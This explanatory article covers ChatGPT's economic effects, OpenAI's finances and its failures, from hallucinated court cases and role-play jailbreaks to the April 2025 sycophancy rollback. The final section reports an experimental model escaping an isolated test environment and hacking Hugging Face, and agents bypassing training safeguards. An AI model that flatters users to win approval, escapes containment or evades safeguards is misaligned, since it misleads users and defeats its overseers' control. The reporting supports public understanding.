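Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) started with 19,265 tasks from a US government database of occupations, such as drafting a document or repairing a machine. They used an OpenAI model to score each task on whether ChatGPT, or software built on similar models, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. They averaged the scores for each occupation, then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate each company's mix of occupations. In the March 2024 version of their paper, they estimated average exposure at 40% for white-collar occupations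 and 9% for blue-collar and service ones.

They then sorted US companies into five groups by exposure and followed their shares from 30 November to 14 December 2022. Shares in the most exposed fifth returned 0.44 percentage points a day more than those in the least exposed fifth, which adds up to almost 5% over the 11 trading days. The gap persisted when they compared companies within the same industry, left out the technology sector and adjusted for general market movements. They saw no obvious trend in the same direction beforehand and no reversal afterwards. In the first version of the paper, the gap had widened to over 9% by the end of March 2023.

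Many companies did not share in the gain. Shares in finance and transport companies lost value overall, and property companies more exposed to generative AI did worse than those less exposed. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that new competitors might displace some existing firms. They think the companies that gained did so because investors expected them to replace labour with cheaper software. After the launch, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had about 8% fewer job advertisements.

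Olivier Dessaint, a finance scholar who discussed the paper at a conference, questioned that explanation in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025). He pointed out that a score based on time saved may pick out the tasks where software replaces people, which would build the conclusion into the measurement. He also found it odd that the estimates implied a loss of value for firms where AI would help only with workers' secondary tasks, since making workers more productive should also add value. He proposed using a country without access to ChatGPT as a comparison. These objections do more to weaken the explanation of why exposed firms gained than the finding that they did.

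The bigger difficulty is that the result rests on one fortnight. In a conference discussion with the same title as the paper, *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Whelan (2025) recommended testing the measure on later events, such as the release of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also asked whether the change in value was permanent, and whether investors had changed their forecasts of profits or only the rate at which they discounted them. The distinction matters because on launch day, 30 November, Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the Nasdaq share index jumped more than 4%. Companies full of office workers may respond to interest rates differently from companies full of drivers and builders. The researchers' adjustments should remove part of that effect, but with a single launch date nobody can be sure they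 removed it all.

### OpenAI's accounts and the doubts of late 2026

OpenAI had little revenue and large costs when it launched ChatGPT. Documents that Kahn described projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022. They put spending at $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other costs, and the net loss at $544.5 million. The loss matches the sum of those costs, so it seems to leave out the revenue, which would reduce it to about $515 million. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, but its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023.

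OpenAI's spending commitments also grew. In September 2025 it signed a contract to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, starting in 2027, according to Stanford HAI. That averages $60 billion a year. At the end of November 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection based on subscriptions and recent use, was about $50 billion. The company had expected nearly 20% more, Deutscher wrote. It had also reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, but was still seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with a reported $29 billion in January 2023.

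The news about OpenAI's revenue came out while technology shares were unsettled. In early November the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the fall to votes in the US midterm elections for limits on data centres. Two weeks later the Nasdaq lost 10% in a week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12%.

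Some of this had causes other than investors' judgement of generative AI. Nvidia's problems included a delayed financial filing, an investigation by the US markets regulator and the brief departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Interest rates were also rising. Anthropic's shares gained 4% on the day Nvidia's fell 8%. Croucher argued that investors were mainly reconsidering how companies paid for AI. He cited a European Central Bank review which found that most of the largest American cloud companies were spending more cash than they generated and borrowing the difference. It also found that their earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations. Croucher compared the situation to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when demand eventually caught up with the new networks but many of the companies that built them went bankrupt.

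### Did the launch cause the boom?

The generative AI boom might not have happened for years without ChatGPT. Or a boom may have been coming anyway, and ChatGPT only made it start sooner and influenced the form it took. These two possibilities need to be assessed separately.

There is little evidence that the generative AI boom depended on ChatGPT. Investors were already paying high prices for generative AI start-ups in October 2022, and Google had LaMDA and Anthropic had Claude. OpenAI already planned to release GPT-4 with a few chatbots in early 2023, so even if it had shelved ChatGPT, the public would probably have had something better within months. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering on Bing, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft the previous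 summer. ChatGPT's success may have raised the price of Microsoft's January 2023 deal or hastened the new Bing, but it can't have started either.

Google and Anthropic are the best evidence that the launch changed other companies' decisions. Google had had the technology for 18 months, but changed its mind about releasing it within weeks of the launch. Anthropic said it offered Claude partly because public systems had improved. Without ChatGPT, both might have waited, at least until GPT-4. OpenAI feared that a rival would move first, which suggests that a different outcome was plausible, though nothing Google or Anthropic did suggests that either was about to.

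Having a comparable model also didn't guarantee a boom. Character.AI, founded by two of the researchers behind LaMDA, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, and Meta had tried BlenderBot and Galactica, but none of them had an effect like ChatGPT's. This doesn't show that only ChatGPT could have succeeded, because some of them were worse and Character.AI offered invented personalities for entertainment. But it makes it less safe to assume that the next chatbot would have had the same effect, whoever released it.

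The investment data are weak evidence of the effect of ChatGPT's launch itself, because Nvidia's sales and the Stanford figures would probably look much the same by 2026 if the boom had begun with GPT-4 the following spring. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It treats the launch as a sudden shock and studies company registrations in China up to the end of 2024. Areas with more AI expertise saw a surge in new small firms, which the paper estimates at 6% of all new firms nationally. But Ernie Bot and many other Chinese models also came out in that period, so the result measures the effect of generative AI after November 2022 more than the effect of ChatGPT. The event study isolates the launch better because it covers only two weeks, before any rival had responded. If its adjustments for interest rates are adequate, it shows that the launch changed investors'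 beliefs, though it cannot show how long they would have kept their old ones if OpenAI had waited for GPT-4.

The launch therefore most likely brought the boom forward by a few months, perhaps by more at Google and Anthropic. Even a short head start could matter, since it made OpenAI the best-known name in the field before its larger competitors had a product.

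## Failures and new versions, from the first jailbreaks to the sycophancy rollback

OpenAI described ChatGPT's main faults in its launch post. The chatbot sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or nonsensical, which researchers call hallucination. It might say it didn't know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions. Later versions reduced some of these faults, but in April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

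### Why false answers were hard to fix

OpenAI gave three reasons. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth, because the reward model had learned which answers people preferred, and a person who didn't check the facts could prefer a confident mistake. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. The sample answers that trainers wrote could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the trainer knows. If a trainer gives the date of an obscure battle and the model has never learned it, the example teaches the model to state dates confidently whether or not it has learned them. If the trainer admits to not knowing, the model may learn to withhold a date it could have given correctly.

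OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. ChatGPT's flattery of users in 2025 had a similar cause.

Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it. According to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, the moderators complained that the answers were often wrong but typically looked good, and that many people posted them without the expertise or willingness to check them. Users posted thousands of these answers, and recognising a bad one often required a careful reading by someone who knew the subject. This had "effectively swamped" the site's volunteers, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*. The moderators did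 not give an error rate, but even a moderate one would have been a problem because ChatGPT produced answers much faster than volunteers could check them.

In a New York court case, lawyers relied on ChatGPT's legal research without checking it. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, used ChatGPT to research a reply for the federal court, and it invented decisions that supported his argument. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases it cited.

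In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases ChatGPT had invented, "gibberish". The fake decision named three real appeals judges, one of whom belonged to a different court. It began as a claim over one man's death but became another man's claim that the airline had kept him off an overbooked flight. It also cited other cases that did not exist.

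Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had also failed to find the full text of *Varghese*, but testified that he "just never thought it could be made up." When the court demanded copies, LoDuca submitted excerpts from the fake decisions, and the lawyers did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May. Castel penalized the two men and their firm for bad faith, including false statements to the court. He ordered them to pay $5,000. They also had to write to every judge named as an author of the six fake opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper.

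### A data leak and a ban in Italy

OpenAI traced a ChatGPT failure on 20 March 2023 to a bug in the open-source software that connected its servers to a store of user data. If a server cancelled a request before collecting the reply, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next request might pick it up, even if that request came from a different user. A change OpenAI made to its servers that morning had made cancellations much more common.

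A bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug. The company believed that very few people's data had been revealed to someone else.

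Ten days after the leak, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access there. The leak had helped prompt the investigation, but the authority's objections were broader. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four: OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms required them to be at least 13.

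The objection about accuracy made hallucination a legal problem as well as a technical one. In April Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, complained that ChatGPT had described him as jailed for bribery. He had been a whistleblower and had never been charged with a crime.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority's statement of 12 April, set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and ask users in Italy to declare their age. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The German broadcaster DW reported that users could now stop OpenAI from training on their conversations, and that a notice warned them of possible errors about "people, places or facts".

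The legal dispute continued for three more years. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI in February 2024, so the Garante no longer had the authority to fine the company. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

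### Jailbreaks and GPT-4

Users also found ways to make ChatGPT answer requests it was supposed to refuse, and Vice reported that they began doing so within hours of the launch. These workarounds, known as jailbreaks, often relied on role-play. Training made refusals likely but could not guarantee one for every wording of a request.

OpenAI expected some of this. It had asked users to report harmful answers and offered those who did a chance to win up to $500 in credits. It then used feedback from ChatGPT's users to train GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023 to Plus subscribers and developers. OpenAI (2023) said it had spent six months making the model safer, with early feedback from more than 50 outside experts. In its internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual answers.

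Both figures are relative, so they do not show how often GPT-4 still failed. If GPT-3.5 had answered half of its questions factually, for example, a 40% improvement would raise the share to 70%, leaving three answers in ten wrong. OpenAI still listed hallucinations and adversarial prompts, which include jailbreaks, among GPT-4's limitations. *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the model kept inventing information despite top-level scores on tests such as the bar exam. Schwartz and LoDuca filed their brief two weeks before GPT-4 came out, so it is not evidence against that model.

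### From GPT-4o to reasoning models

GPT-4 had been available only to paying users of ChatGPT. In May 2024 OpenAI brought GPT-4o, a model of similar ability, to the free version. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) described it as a single neural network that could take in text, images and sound. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had used one model to turn speech into text, another to write a reply, and a third to read it aloud. With GPT-4 this took an average of 5.4 seconds, and the model writing the reply could not detect the speaker's tone. GPT-4o could respond to speech in about a third of a second on average, although OpenAI did not release the new voice mode until later.

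GPT-4o also handled many languages more efficiently. In OpenAI's example, a short greeting in Gujarati took 33 tokens instead of 145, while the same greeting in English went from 27 to 24. Fewer tokens mean less computing, so the change helped most in languages whose text earlier models had broken into many small pieces.

The next major change was to let models work on a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first version of o1, known internally as "Strawberry", on 12 September 2024. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, reported that it spent more time computing an answer so that it could solve multi-step problems. Users got slower replies but better results in mathematics, coding and science.

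ChatGPT began searching the web in late 2024, which let it look up recent facts instead of relying only on its training. In February 2025 OpenAI added Deep Research, which spent 5 to 30 minutes searching for information and writing a report. OpenAI warned that the tool might mistake rumours for reliable information and often failed to convey how uncertain its findings were.

### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

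Between May 2024 and April 2025 OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The one it completed on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

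By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

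OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that training combined several reward signals, such as whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had said in its first post that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the new element may have been their use as a separate reward.

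An invented example shows how an extra reward can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training scores each reply like this:

reward = quality + w × approval

Suppose a reply's total score is its quality score plus w times its approval score. A candid reply scores 1.0 on quality and 0.2 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If w is 0.3, the candid reply has the higher total, 1.06 to 0.97. The flattering reply is 0.3 behind on quality and 0.7 ahead on approval, so training begins to favour it once w passes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At 0.5, it leads by 1.15 to 1.10.

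Two changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. If w stays at 0.3 but the weight on quality is halved, the flattering reply wins by 0.62 to 0.56. Halving the weight on quality would not have changed the winner if approval had no weight. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the example illustrates its explanation but does not test it.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. The company had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the approval process.

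OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on these tests, so the result was weak evidence that the update was good for people.

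The expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update because users had liked it. In the second post, the company called this "the wrong call". The only detailed account of the decision is OpenAI's own, but it is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

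OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The company also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

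### GPT-5 and the protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which could answer immediately or reason first. A component called a router chose between models of different ability based on the difficulty of the task, so users no longer had to pick one. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and users who had grown attached to its personality protested. The company soon restored it for paying subscribers but later discontinued it.

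As in April, many users wanted something that critics considered bad for them. But the protesters weren't asking for the version that had caused the alarm, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and people may miss a familiar conversational style without wanting flattery. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which offered a choice of personalities, including "friendly", "efficient" and "cynical". It had promised such a choice in its first post about the rollback. The options let users pick a tone that suits their taste, and a chatbot with a friendly tone can still tell someone that their plan is bad.

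Sycophancy is hard to measure from the outside. In one count, ChatGPT began its replies with words such as "yes" or "correct" nearly ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". This could reflect a tendency to agree, but people also ask many questions where the right answer is yes. A better test would use questions with known answers and check whether the model changes its reply when the user expresses a mistaken opinion.

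### Lawsuits over users' mental health

In September 2025, after a 16-year-old died by suicide, OpenAI announced plans to restrict users under 18. In December it introduced further protections, including a ban on romantic role-play with minors and more caution about eating disorders. It also worked with 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other doctors on how ChatGPT should respond to people in a mental health emergency.

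A series of lawsuits in 2026 blamed ChatGPT for contributing to suicides, mental health crises and acts of violence. The plaintiffs argued that the chatbot's design was defective and its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI disputed liability, arguing that ChatGPT was an interactive service and so did not fall under traditional product-liability law. Under that law, a manufacturer can be responsible for a defective design even if nobody proves that it was careless.

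OpenAI's posts about the April 2025 update are relevant to the argument over safeguards because the company admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy and that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns. But the update was in use for only a few days, and the admission cannot establish what caused any particular death or crisis. A court would have to examine the person's conversations and circumstances to determine that.

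### The GPT-6 models

By 2026 new versions were changing what ChatGPT could do as much as how well it answered. GPT-5.4, released in March, was better at operating a computer by itself. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that makes presentations, spreadsheets and other documents from a user's files and connected apps. GPT-6 followed in September in three versions, which from least to most capable were Luna, Sol and Astra. Brockman described Astra as an early form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Part of Astra's design made it more efficient but harder to monitor. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in Sol and Astra versions.

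Models that can take actions may take ones nobody asked for. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That autumn OpenAI paused training on its latest models after reports that agents were bypassing safeguards in the training environment.
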